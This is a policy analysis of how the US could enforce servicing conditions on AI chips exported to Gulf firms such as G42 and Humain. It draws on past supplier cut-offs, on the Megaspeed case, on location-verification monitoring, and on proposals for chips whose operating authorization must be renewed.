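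The restriction could take effect at once because a terminal is useless without a network that someone else runs. An F-35, by contrast, can take off without contacting anyone, and a GPU can run a program without contacting Nvidia. The closest equivalent to Starshield in an AI cluster is vGPU licensing from a server that Nvidia hosts, which can idle virtual machines within days.

### Research on arms as influence

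Governments often justify arms exports by saying that they give the supplier influence, and political scientists have tried to test this. In *Arms as Influence*, Sislin (1994) collected 191 American attempts to influence recipients through arms between 1950 and 1992. He used logit analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how 16 candidate factors changed the probability of success. These covered the attempt itself, the recipient, the supplier, the relationship between them, and the international system, so dependence on American equipment is only one of many things that might decide the outcome.

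Such a dataset is hard to apply to chips for two reasons. Most of its cases date from the Cold War, when an unhappy recipient could often turn to the Soviet Union instead. It also counts attempts at influence, so it can miss recipients that complied because they expected trouble if they didn't. BIS would want a servicing condition to have this kind of influence, which would leave almost no evidence.

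Krause (1991) separates three kinds of influence in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*. Bargaining power is roughly the ability to extract a particular concession. Structural power shapes the choices available to the recipient, and hegemonic power shapes what the recipient wants. The US may have considerable structural power over F-35 buyers, whose air forces plan around American data, even if it could rarely use the aircraft to win a specific concession. G42's reliance on Nvidia's software and American tenants seems to give the US similar power. But a servicing condition needs bargaining power, because it demands a specific act, such as dropping a customer.

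### What carries over to chips

| Case | What the US withdrew | Speed of loss | Recipient's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's F-14s | Technicians and parts | Operational aircraft halved in about four years of war | No lasting change |
| Afghan Black Hawks | Most contracted mechanics | Readiness halved in a month | No demand to comply with |
| Ukraine's F-16 jammers | Reprogramming, reportedly, along with weapons and intelligence | Unknown; depended on Russian radars | Accepted a ceasefire proposal within a week |
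| Saudi aircraft | Some bombs and refueling, but not maintenance | No clear loss | Bombing continued for years |

These cases support, but do not prove, the idea that capability falls fastest where the supplier's own staff do the maintenance. The Black Hawk is the best evidence for it, and the AC-208 is some evidence against it. Iran's F-14 fleet fits better than it first appears, because it may have declined sharply when the American technicians left and more slowly once Iranians had learned to do without them. The CIA's figures begin more than a year after the technicians left, when only about 39% of the F-14s were operational.

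For a cluster, the number of engineers the recipient employs therefore matters as well as its stock of GPUs. BIS could ask what share of faults the recipient's staff fix without calling Nvidia, the server maker or the integrator. If they fix 90%, withdrawing the suppliers' engineers would achieve little. Even a recipient with no engineers of its own would probably lose capacity much more slowly than the Afghan air force did, because a helicopter needs regular maintenance to keep flying, while most GPUs run for years without any. If 5% of a cluster's servers crashed each month, the worst rate IBM reported, and nobody repaired them, the cluster would take more than a year to lose half its servers.

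The cases also suggest that dependence alone doesn't make a buyer obey. Saudi Arabia depended heavily on its suppliers, but they weren't willing to stop maintaining its jets. Iran lost its supplier and put up with a weaker air force. Ukraine gave way when the US withdrew help Ukraine needed immediately, asked for a concession it could tolerate, and restored the help as soon as it agreed.

G42 could meet a demand to drop one Chinese customer at least as easily as Ukraine made its concession, and Nvidia could restore support quickly. But the cut-off would do G42 little harm in the first few months, so it would have time to look for substitutes and lobby Washington.

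## Judge whether the threat would be carried out

Washington would probably punish G42 or Humain for a serious breach, but it is unlikely to keep either one cut off long enough to do much damage. Since 2022 it has several times stopped American companies from supporting foreign customers, or threatened to. Only one of those cut-offs, against a Chinese memory maker, clearly lasted more than a year. Washington lifted two others within about six weeks in exchange for concessions from China. It also let Nvidia keep sending parts to a company it was investigating for diverting chips to China.

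### When a threat is enough to deter

A recipient that cares only about money will keep to a condition if the expected cost of breaking it exceeds the gain:

p × c × L > G

- p is the chance that the US detects the breach.
- c is the chance that a cut-off follows.
- L is the loss that the cut-off causes.
- G is what the recipient gains from the breach.

Take a cluster worth $3 billion as an illustration. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites Malaysian trade records that value GB300s at about $45,000 each, so $3 billion would buy roughly 67,000. Suppose that a cut-off would cost the owner 10% of the cluster's value, which is near the pessimistic end of the earlier central estimate for three years. With p at 0.5 and c at 0.4, the expected cost is:

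0.5 × 0.4 × $300 million = $60 million

Whether $60 million is enough depends on the breach. Renting 10,000 GPUs to a forbidden customer for three months uses about 22 million GPU-hours. If that customer pays $1 an hour more than a lawful one would, G is $22 million and the threat works. If the GPUs would otherwise sit idle and the customer pays $4 an hour, G is about $86 million and the threat fails. It also fails for a one-year lease at the $1 premium, where G is $88 million.

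The result depends heavily on how long the cut-off lasts. A normal stock of spares would probably cover the first year of failures, so L is close to zero if Washington gives in after six weeks, and c should be the chance of a cut-off that lasts well over a year. The main exception is a recipient whose outside customers would leave quickly over missing security patches. If their leaving raised L to 40% of the cluster's value, the expected cost would be $240 million.

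Denial of new chips changes the result much more. Let d be the chance of denial after a detected breach and D the resulting loss. The recipient is then deterred if:

p × (c × L + d × D) > G

Suppose the recipient expects to earn $1.5 billion from chips it still wants to buy, and that d is 0.6. The expected cost becomes:

0.5 × (0.4 × $300 million + 0.6 × $1,500 million) = $510 million

Denial accounts for $450 million of that. For a recipient that has finished building, or has found another supplier, D is close to zero and the expected cost falls back to $60 million. (These formulas assume that the recipient weighs a small chance of a large loss at its average cost. A cautious one would be easier to deter.)

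All these inputs are made up except the price of a GPU. The one that past cases tell us most about is c.

### Toolmakers leave YMTC

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production there without an export license. Within about a week, two American toolmakers, KLA and Lam Research, stopped supporting the machines they had installed at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of NAND flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives. They also stopped installing new machines and withdrew their staff.

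BIS added YMTC to the Entity List that December. BIS head Alan Estevez said the additions would restrict China's ability to use AI and other technologies for military modernization, according to the trade notice *export restrictions imposed on 36 entities*.

YMTC suffered at first. It reportedly laid off up to a tenth of its staff and delayed a second factory, and Apple shelved a plan to buy its chips. TrendForce predicted that the company might have to leave the advanced NAND market by 2024. Instead, YMTC raised about $7 billion, much of it from state-backed investors, and bought more Chinese tools. By 2025 it was selling chips of a more advanced design and had roughly a tenth of the world market. TrendForce had overestimated the damage, much as the CIA did with Iran's F-14s.

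Nobody outside YMTC can say how much output it lost because the engineers left, since BIS had stopped new tools at the same time and collapsing memory prices led most producers to cut back. A similar cut-off would probably do less damage to a GPU cluster, because a cluster needs Nvidia's engineers far less often than a memory factory needs the toolmaker's.

BIS kept its restrictions on a Chinese company in place for more than three years, which is the best evidence that Washington can sustain a cut-off. But BIS was trying to hold the company back and never offered to restore service in return for better behavior, so a recipient in Abu Dhabi would learn little from the case about how Washington treats a partner.

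### ASML's engineers stay in China

The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, and Chinese chipmakers own many of its older models. When the October 2022 rules came out, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Its other employees could continue, so the Chinese chipmakers kept most of their support.

In 2024, US officials asked the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some of its machines in China. That August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's permits for servicing and spare parts expire at the end of the year. The prime minister, Dick Schoof, said his government would take ASML's economic interests into account. China had become ASML's largest market, accounting for more than a third of its 2024 sales.

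The Dutch chose to keep control of the decision. In September 2024 they extended their export licensing to two older ASML models that had been under US rules. No general halt to servicing followed. ASML has to ask the Dutch government about the most sensitive work, but it has kept a large service business in China.

American lawmakers are still trying to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, through a Senate proposal described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. If Congress passed the proposal and it covered servicing, Washington would have to penalize ASML, a close ally's most valuable company, to enforce it.

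ASML's case is weak evidence about c for Nvidia's own engineers, because BIS can restrict them directly. It is more relevant to the other firms needed for a cut-off, such as Taiwanese server makers and Emirati integrators, whose governments would weigh their own interests.

### Design software and jet engines, May to July 2025

The US used cut-offs most openly as leverage in 2025. In April, China had restricted exports of rare earths, including the magnets that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. The two governments agreed to a truce in May, but Washington complained that China was still holding back supplies. In late May, BIS told the three leading makers of chip-design software (Synopsys, Cadence and Germany's Siemens) that they needed export licenses for China. It also suspended licenses that let GE Aerospace supply engines for China's C919 airliner, which had no domestic engine ready.

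Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services. Chinese designers could generally keep using their installed software until their license keys expired, much as a cluster owner could keep using its drivers. Shares in Chinese competitors such as Empyrean rose.

Both cut-offs ended in early July, about six weeks after they began. After talks in London, China agreed to speed up approvals for rare earths, and the US lifted its restrictions in return. The tactic worked for Washington, or at least undid part of what China had done. But nobody had accused the software companies' customers or the C919's maker of breaking a condition, so even a customer that kept every condition would have lost service. A recipient that expects to lose support whenever its government quarrels with Washington has less reason to keep its promises.

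Six weeks was also long enough to do the vendor some harm. When Synopsys missed its revenue forecast that September, it partly blamed the restrictions for disrupting new projects in China.

### Permission by the year for Samsung and SK Hynix

The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China, using American tools. BIS exempted their factories from the October 2022 rules for a year, and in 2023 it gave them standing permission to receive tools and parts without individual export licenses.

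In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the permission at the end of the year. It intended to approve what the factories needed to keep running, but nothing that would expand or upgrade them. BIS expected to receive about 1,000 more export license applications a year as a result. The companies and the South Korean government lobbied against the withdrawal, and shortly before the deadline BIS agreed to annual approvals for 2026.

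The factories don't seem to have lost any service. The US gave up a threat that would have hurt an ally, but kept a decision that it makes every year. Neither company had broken a rule, so the case also doesn't show how the US would punish a violation. The outcome suggests that Washington will look for ways to keep a partner's existing equipment running while limiting what the partner can add.

### Megaspeed kept getting parts

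Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Washington blacklisted in November 2026, is a much closer match for a chip recipient. BIS began investigating it in 2024 over suspected diversion to China and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a Commerce and Justice department statement reported by ABC News. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* notes that the authorities haven't established a violation.

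Nvidia banned sales to Megaspeed but did not cut off support. A company spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, Stanciuc reports. In November 2025 Nvidia also said that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. Both accounts come from Nvidia, which has an interest in showing that it had permission. But if they are accurate, Nvidia and the US government deliberately kept up support for a customer under suspicion.

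Commerce hasn't explained why. It may have wanted to avoid punishing a company before proving wrongdoing, or to keep Nvidia's inspectors welcome at Megaspeed's sites. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the blacklisting to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News.

Denial of new chips was also incomplete. The trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, five months after the ban. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia reported 50,000 fewer chips to US officials than its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. This is consistent with the difference between the about 86,000 GPUs in Nvidia's inventory and the more than 136,000 that Megaspeed reportedly bought. If Nvidia and the government could miss 50,000 GPUs at a company they were already watching, a p of 0.5 seems too high for a less conspicuous breach.

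BIS put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's ban. It will review any application to supply them with a presumption of denial. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that listed firms struggle to get spare parts and updates. If Megaspeed still has all 136,000 GPUs, the earlier estimate of 290 repairs or replacements a month rises to about 450.

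However, Megaspeed may lose its buildings before it runs out of parts. *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that DayOne, a data center operator, is ending the contract under which it leased 18 megawatts to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, which would power about 9,000 GB300s at TrendForce's rate. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's government has told data centers not to host the listed companies or provide services to them. A cluster without a building loses all its capacity at once, so for a tenant like Megaspeed the loss from a listing could be far above 10%.

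G42 and Humain don't have the same weakness, because they are building their own sites with their governments' backing, and neither Abu Dhabi nor Riyadh is likely to evict its national champion. Blacklisting either company could still frighten off lenders, contractors and American tenants.

### Nvidia halts shipments to four countries

On November 26, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The FT's sources didn't know whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the November 2026 rule, which added export licensing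 requirements for these four countries and Brazil.

The reports cover servers that buyers had ordered but not received. They don't mention replacement parts, drivers or technical support, so on current evidence this is a denial of new chips, not a cut-off. Spare GPUs could also be delayed, because a replacement GPU is itself an advanced chip and a cautious supplier might hold it until its lawyers were satisfied. That would be an accidental and probably brief cut-off, but nobody has reported one.

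Even so, legal uncertainty can evidently stop a vendor much faster than a political decision can. Nvidia's halt came about a week after the rule took effect, without any finding against most of the buyers, while Washington took about two years to go from investigating Megaspeed to listing it.

It can also stop lawful business. One cloud executive told the FT that there was "no guidance on execution" while the 90-day deadline was already running, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). Lenders have held back about $500 million from Aolani, a Singapore company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. If vendors halt shipments to careful and careless buyers alike, the careful ones gain nothing from their caution.

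### What restrains Washington

China's ability to retaliate has probably been the strongest restraint on the United States so far. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China tightened its controls on rare earths the next month, and the two governments agreed to another truce. BIS then suspended the new rule for a year, six weeks after issuing it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS listed a company in October 2025 and no one else until Megaspeed, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026).

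Allies have faced the same pressure. In September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

Washington wants a great deal from the Gulf states, though they have no equivalent of rare earths. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia has promised nearly $1 trillion. Such pledges tend to shrink in practice, but no administration wants them withdrawn. Both countries also host American forces. And because the most likely breach by G42 would involve a Chinese customer, punishing it could also annoy Beijing.

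American companies would object too. Nvidia would lose little from the parts sales, since a recipient with 35,000 GPUs might need 1,400 replacements in a year, worth about $63 million at $45,000 each. The larger risk to Nvidia is that the recipient, and other buyers watching, would place their next orders elsewhere. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though this included some sales to Taiwan and China. OpenAI and Microsoft would also lobby hard for any site where they were tenants.

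The last worry is that a cut-off would send buyers to Huawei. This is a reasonable concern about countries that haven't chosen a supplier yet, and about G42 once its American tenants have left. It is a stronger reason to threaten a cut-off than to carry one out.

### What favors action

Congress is the main source of pressure in the other direction. Senator Pete Ricketts had campaigned for Megaspeed to be listed, and Stanciuc reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that "commerce has the pen." Commerce acted within about two weeks of the dispute becoming public, after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed had made front-page news.

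Publicity seems to have mattered more than any new proof. If so, Congress would help much less against a Gulf recipient, because the conditions on its chips are secret. A senator can't easily complain that G42 has broken a reporting requirement that only the government and the company have seen. The Senate is considering bills that would let Congress review export licenses for chip sales to China, but those wouldn't reveal the terms given to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

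The vendor's legal exposure may be a more dependable source of pressure. Once Nvidia knows of a violation, General Prohibition Ten makes servicing the affected chips risky whether or not BIS wants a confrontation. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company has similarly told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

Nvidia has also become more willing to give up revenue. In November it said it had stopped shipping Hopper-generation chips to China, although it had US approval and had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jensen Huang returned as chief executive on November 23, and people familiar with the matter told the FT they saw little sign that he would relax the company's enforcement of the new rule.

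But a vendor's fear of prosecution depends on what the government tells it. The Commerce Department reportedly let Nvidia supply Megaspeed with parts, and that permission mostly removes the legal risk. Washington can therefore keep Nvidia from cutting off a buyer as easily as it can push Nvidia to do so.

### Does dependence on American technology last?

Some people in government and industry think that selling chips abroad gives the US lasting influence. Huang has long argued that the US should keep selling to Chinese companies so that they stay dependent on American technology. Lutnick similarly said in July 2025 that the US should sell China enough for its developers to get hooked on American systems. On this view, programmers who build on CUDA find it hard to leave, and a country that runs on Nvidia's chips will buy the next generation too. ChinaTechNews.com notes that China's leading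 AI labs still rely heavily on Nvidia's processors, despite Beijing's efforts to replace them.

Tang and Tran (2026) are more doubtful in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They write that once chips are in China, "U.S. leverage is inherently limited," because inspectors can hardly check who uses them. They also think the buyer's government can influence whether dependence develops. Beijing has reportedly made some companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing foreign ones. Chinese companies may therefore rely on the H200 only until Chinese factories catch up.

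Tang and Tran add that conditions can weaken the leverage behind them, because each new layer of monitoring gives a buyer another reason to look for chips that come without conditions. They contrast chips that a buyer owns with rented computing power, which a cloud provider can in principle cut off in real time. Someone who thinks installed chips can't be taken back would therefore prefer to have American companies run the data center and rent out its computing power.

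The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of leverage. Huang's argument is mostly about the next purchase, when a dependent buyer would be hurt by being denied new chips. It does little to show that Washington can control chips already sold. The skeptics are right to doubt that control, at least for the first year or two, but much of their evidence comes from China, which has Huawei and a government determined to buy from it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no comparable chip industry. They will probably depend on foreign suppliers for many years, though they can choose between American and Chinese ones.

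### A rough estimate of c

| Case | What the US stopped or threatened | How long it lasted | What the other side did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | Toolmakers' support and new tools | More than three years | Raised state money, bought Chinese tools | US never offered terms |
| ASML in China | Support by American staff; asked the Dutch to stop more | No general halt | Other staff carried on | Dutch kept the decision |
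| Design software | Sales and support | About six weeks | China eased rare-earth exports | Trade deal |
| C919 engines | New engines | About six weeks | China eased rare-earth exports | Trade deal |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | Standing permission for tools and parts | No apparent loss of service | Lobbied | Annual approvals |
| Megaspeed | New sales from June 2025, parts from November 2026 | A few weeks so far, for parts | Denies wrongdoing | Continuing |

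A cut-off of parts and support lasted more than a year in only one of these six cases, though Megaspeed's could become the second. None of the six involved a state-backed partner that had broken a condition, and Belavia, which comes closest, kept its access to parts after its jets flew to Russia. Six cases are far too few to estimate a reliable frequency, and they leave out any threat that worked without Washington having to act on it.

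For G42 or Humain, about 0.1 seems a reasonable guess for c, the chance that a proven breach would lead to a cut-off lasting more than a year, though anything from 0.05 to 0.25 would be defensible. A short or partial cut-off is more likely, perhaps 0.3 to 0.5, but would do them little harm. For a private cloud company with little political support in Washington, the chance of a lasting cut-off might be around 0.5, although Megaspeed had well over a year to prepare for one.

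Putting 0.1 into the illustrative example gives:

0.5 × 0.1 × $300 million = $15 million

This expected cost is less than the $22 million the recipient would gain by renting 10,000 GPUs to a forbidden customer for three months at a premium of $1 per GPU-hour. If the threat also includes denying new chips, the expected cost is still $465 million.

It is also easier for Washington to restrict G42's purchases than to cut off its support. BIS only has to let the company's special approval lapse in April 2027 to stop it from buying freely. Before cutting off support, officials would have to agree that a breach had occurred, choose a legal step and defend it to an important partner.

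## Write a servicing condition that can be enforced

A well-drafted condition would mainly help BIS notice a breach, though it can also make a cut-off hurt slightly sooner. BIS should settle the terms before the chips ship, while the recipient still wants something from it. For Humain, that means the next export license. G42 doesn't currently need one, so the best opportunity is the renewal of its special approval in April 2027. The recipient should also sign the conditions, because an export license is issued to the exporter.

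### Decide what counts as evidence

BIS may never get proof of a breach, so the condition should specify what weaker evidence is enough for it to act. Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspecting its data centers (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia's staff had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes." Huang still defended his past denials of diversion, saying he had believed that Megaspeed wasn't sending chips to China. An inspection like that produces little more than suspicion. If the condition makes refusing to open a rack a breach, BIS can act without knowing what was in it.

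Inspections should also be random or at very short notice, as Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment first. Even a surprise visit will not detect a customer who uses the chips remotely, for example from Shenzhen.

Taking inventory is cheaper. BIS could compare the serial numbers of the chips that server makers shipped with those of the chips running at the site and those the recipient returned as faulty. A comparison with the server makers' sales might have revealed the 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's figures for Megaspeed. This check only works if BIS gets the shipping list from the server makers, not the recipient.

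Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, could supply some of this evidence every day. The operator installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends data on errors, temperature and utilization to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can't change anything on the server. Each GPU can also sign a description of its firmware and configuration, which Nvidia checks against the values for a genuine, unmodified chip. Nvidia supports this check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it would work for GB300s but not H100s.

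Nvidia originally presented the service as opt-in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. The service currently monitors just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly bought. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and no penalty for refusing. Refusing may still carry a penalty in practice, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring program to become official partners.

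The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The think tank IAPS had identified delay as the most promising method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A server at a known place exchanges a signal with the chip and times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds gives:

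distance ≤ 100 × t km

A two-millisecond round trip between a server and a chip means the chip is within 200 km of the server. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 64 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi, about 6,400 km away. The operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer.

In practice the estimates are fairly coarse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports making such checks compulsory, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News cites a best-case estimate of 20 miles from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Either would normally be enough to identify the country, but not to show reliably which of several nearby buildings a chip was in. That could matter if the UAE splits up the Stargate campus.

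The more serious limitation is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues. G42 could rent GPUs to a forbidden customer without moving them.

Utilization data might help with this. A site with 35,000 GPUs has about 25 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. BIS could compare the hours the GPUs were busy with the hours billed to approved customers. A hidden customer using 10,000 GPUs would account for 29% of the total and be hard to miss. One using 200 GPUs, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 rule, would account for under 0.6%, so BIS could detect it only if the two sets of records otherwise agreed very closely.

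The recipient could also bill a forbidden customer's hours to a shell company, so BIS would need to know who ultimately owns each customer. Nvidia has begun asking neoclouds for customer lists before allocating chips to them, according to a report relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An employee who knows the real customer may be a better source than these records. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward such whistleblowers, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The Senate passed the bill in May, but it still needed the House's approval then.

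### Don't wait for the Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some monitoring compulsory. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking for diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July it was one of three chip bills that senators planned to add to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office.

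It hadn't become law by December 3. One advocate told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

Feasibility no longer looks like the main obstacle. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

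Even if the bill passes, BIS would need its own condition. Under the March text Rehman quotes, Commerce could choose periodic audits instead of location checks. The bill is also about chips diverted to forbidden destinations, so it wouldn't catch a Chinese company renting GPUs that stay in Abu Dhabi.

### Choose terms for parts and support

No public export license for AI chips seems to limit spares or support, and G42's and Humain's conditions are secret, so there is no model to copy. The nearest public texts are the EAR's rules on replacement parts, Nvidia's standard agreements and BIS's authorization for Belavia. Faisal reports that Nvidia can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule, but Nvidia hasn't published those terms. A right to reclaim chips over construction delays also may not help after a breach of export conditions.

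**A limit on spares** makes a cut-off reduce capacity sooner. It also leaves an honest recipient with idle GPUs whenever a shipment is late. The obvious way to evade the limit is to buy extra racks, declare them as working machines and strip them for parts later. The limit should therefore cover every GPU at the site, whether or not it is installed.

**Requiring the recipient to return each failed GPU before getting a replacement** would stop it from building up a supply of broken boards to salvage and give BIS a reliable count of failures. The EAR already require the owner to return or destroy a part replaced under License Exception RPL, but a condition could make the supplier wait until the failed GPU arrives. If 1,400 GPUs fail in a year and each takes two weeks to return, about 54 would be in transit at any time, so the delay would matter little to a site with some spares. The condition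 stops working once a cut-off begins, because the recipient then has no reason to return anything.

**Yearly support contracts** allow officials to let support lapse instead of taking it away. This is probably the easiest kind of pressure for Washington to apply to a partner. But an honest recipient's lenders and tenants will worry about every renewal. Renewal could also become a formality, especially if American companies depend on the site. The one-year term should also cover vGPU, because a recipient that runs its own license server can otherwise download license files that last three years.

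BIS could also **approve service staff by name**, so that it knew which engineers had worked on the cluster and suppliers could withdraw those who understood it best. But a fault overnight might have to wait for an approved engineer, and the recipient's own engineers would learn by watching anyway. A better condition would require a register of everyone who services the cluster but let the recipient train its staff. Preventing that training would make the site less reliable for every customer, and the UAE would be unlikely to agree to it.

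Finally, suppliers need **the right to stop work without liability**. Nvidia's software agreement already gives it a similar right, but the server maker and the local integrator need one too, or they may keep providing service for fear of a lawsuit. Because an honest recipient could lose support over a mistake, a suspension should end after 30 days unless BIS confirms it in writing. This clause allows suppliers to stop but doesn't require them to, and a local court might refuse to apply it.

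### Put a pause on new chips near the start

After a warning, a pause on deliveries of new chips should not have to wait until feature updates, then parts, then all support have been withheld. Withholding updates and parts does little harm in the first few months, while a missed delivery immediately hurts a recipient that is still building. A pause on deliveries also doesn't affect existing tenants, so Washington is more likely to use it.

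Nvidia sellers have already started doing something similar by refusing to supply GPUs to neoclouds that give any capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). BIS could start with a short pause and keep long-term denial for the worst cases.

| Step | Trigger | What stops | How the recipient ends it |
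|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | Late report or a small gap in the inventory | Nothing | Corrects it within 14 days |
| 2. Pause of new chips and feature updates | Refused inspection or ignored warning | GPU deliveries for expansion and access to new software containers | Admits inspectors and fixes the records |
| 3. Pause of parts | Strong evidence of a forbidden customer or missing chips | Replacement GPUs and network parts | Drops the customer or accounts for the chips |
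| 4. End of support | No remedy 90 days after step 3 | Engineers' help and paid software licenses | Remedies the breach and accepts closer monitoring |
| 5. Long-term denial | Deliberate or repeated breach | All new export licenses | Applies again after a period set by BIS |

Pausing feature updates is mostly a signal, because anyone can download Nvidia's drivers. Steps 2 and 3 should start automatically unless a senior official signs a waiver. Washington could still give in, as it did with Belavia, but the official who signed would have to take responsibility for the decision.

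Whether to withhold security patches is harder to decide. If a cluster's outside customers would leave without the patches, exempting the patches could give up most of the pressure on the cluster's operator.

BIS should exempt security patches from the servicing conditions, because Chinese hackers who broke into an unpatched cluster might steal the computing power that the conditions are meant to deny them. The American companies renting the GPUs would also be exposed, though they had broken no rule. The recipient could probably download the patched drivers even without an exemption.

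The exemption needs limits, since Nvidia often puts security fixes and other improvements in the same release. BIS could allow fixes for the driver branches a cluster already runs, without allowing help with moving to new ones. It could also apply the exemption only while the monitoring software stays on, which would give the recipient a reason to keep reporting after other support ended. BIS would have to authorize the patches explicitly, because General Prohibition Ten might otherwise prevent Nvidia from helping to install them.

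### Chips that need renewed permission

A much stronger tool would be a chip that needs regular permission to run at full performance. The chip would have an allowance, measured in days or computing operations, that runs down. Before it ran out, the owner would load a new authorization signed with the vendor's or regulator's secret key, and the chip would check the signature. If the allowance ran out without a valid new authorization, the chip would slow down sharply. The owner could load the authorization from a file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

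Suppose each authorization lasted 90 days and Washington stopped issuing them halfway through a period. The cluster would lose nearly all its useful capacity within 45 days, whereas ordinary breakdowns would probably reduce it by 10% or less in three years. Renewable authorization could also stop a forbidden training run partway through, and it wouldn't depend on server makers or integrators refusing to help. vGPU licensing already works somewhat like this, but only for virtual machines.

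In 2024, James Petrie proposed building the authorization into firmware, which might work on existing chips with common security features, though a determined owner might defeat it by tampering with the hardware. That year, the think tanks RAND and CNAS also studied controls built into chips. Later proposals would add tamper-resistant enclosures. These are still mostly research designs, and no AI chip on sale seems to require such an authorization. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that adding location checks wouldn't be much work for Nvidia. A feature that can disable a billion-dollar cluster would need far more testing, though.

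Nvidia objects to any such control, arguing that a kill switch would give hackers a way into the chip and that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This argument is strongest against a hidden feature that accepts remote commands, whereas renewable authorization could be public, written into the contract and used offline.

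But it would create new risks. Someone who stole the signing key could authorize smuggled chips, and a software bug or an attack on the signing service could idle honest customers' clusters around the world. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since some buyers would choose Huawei over a chip whose authorization Washington can let expire.

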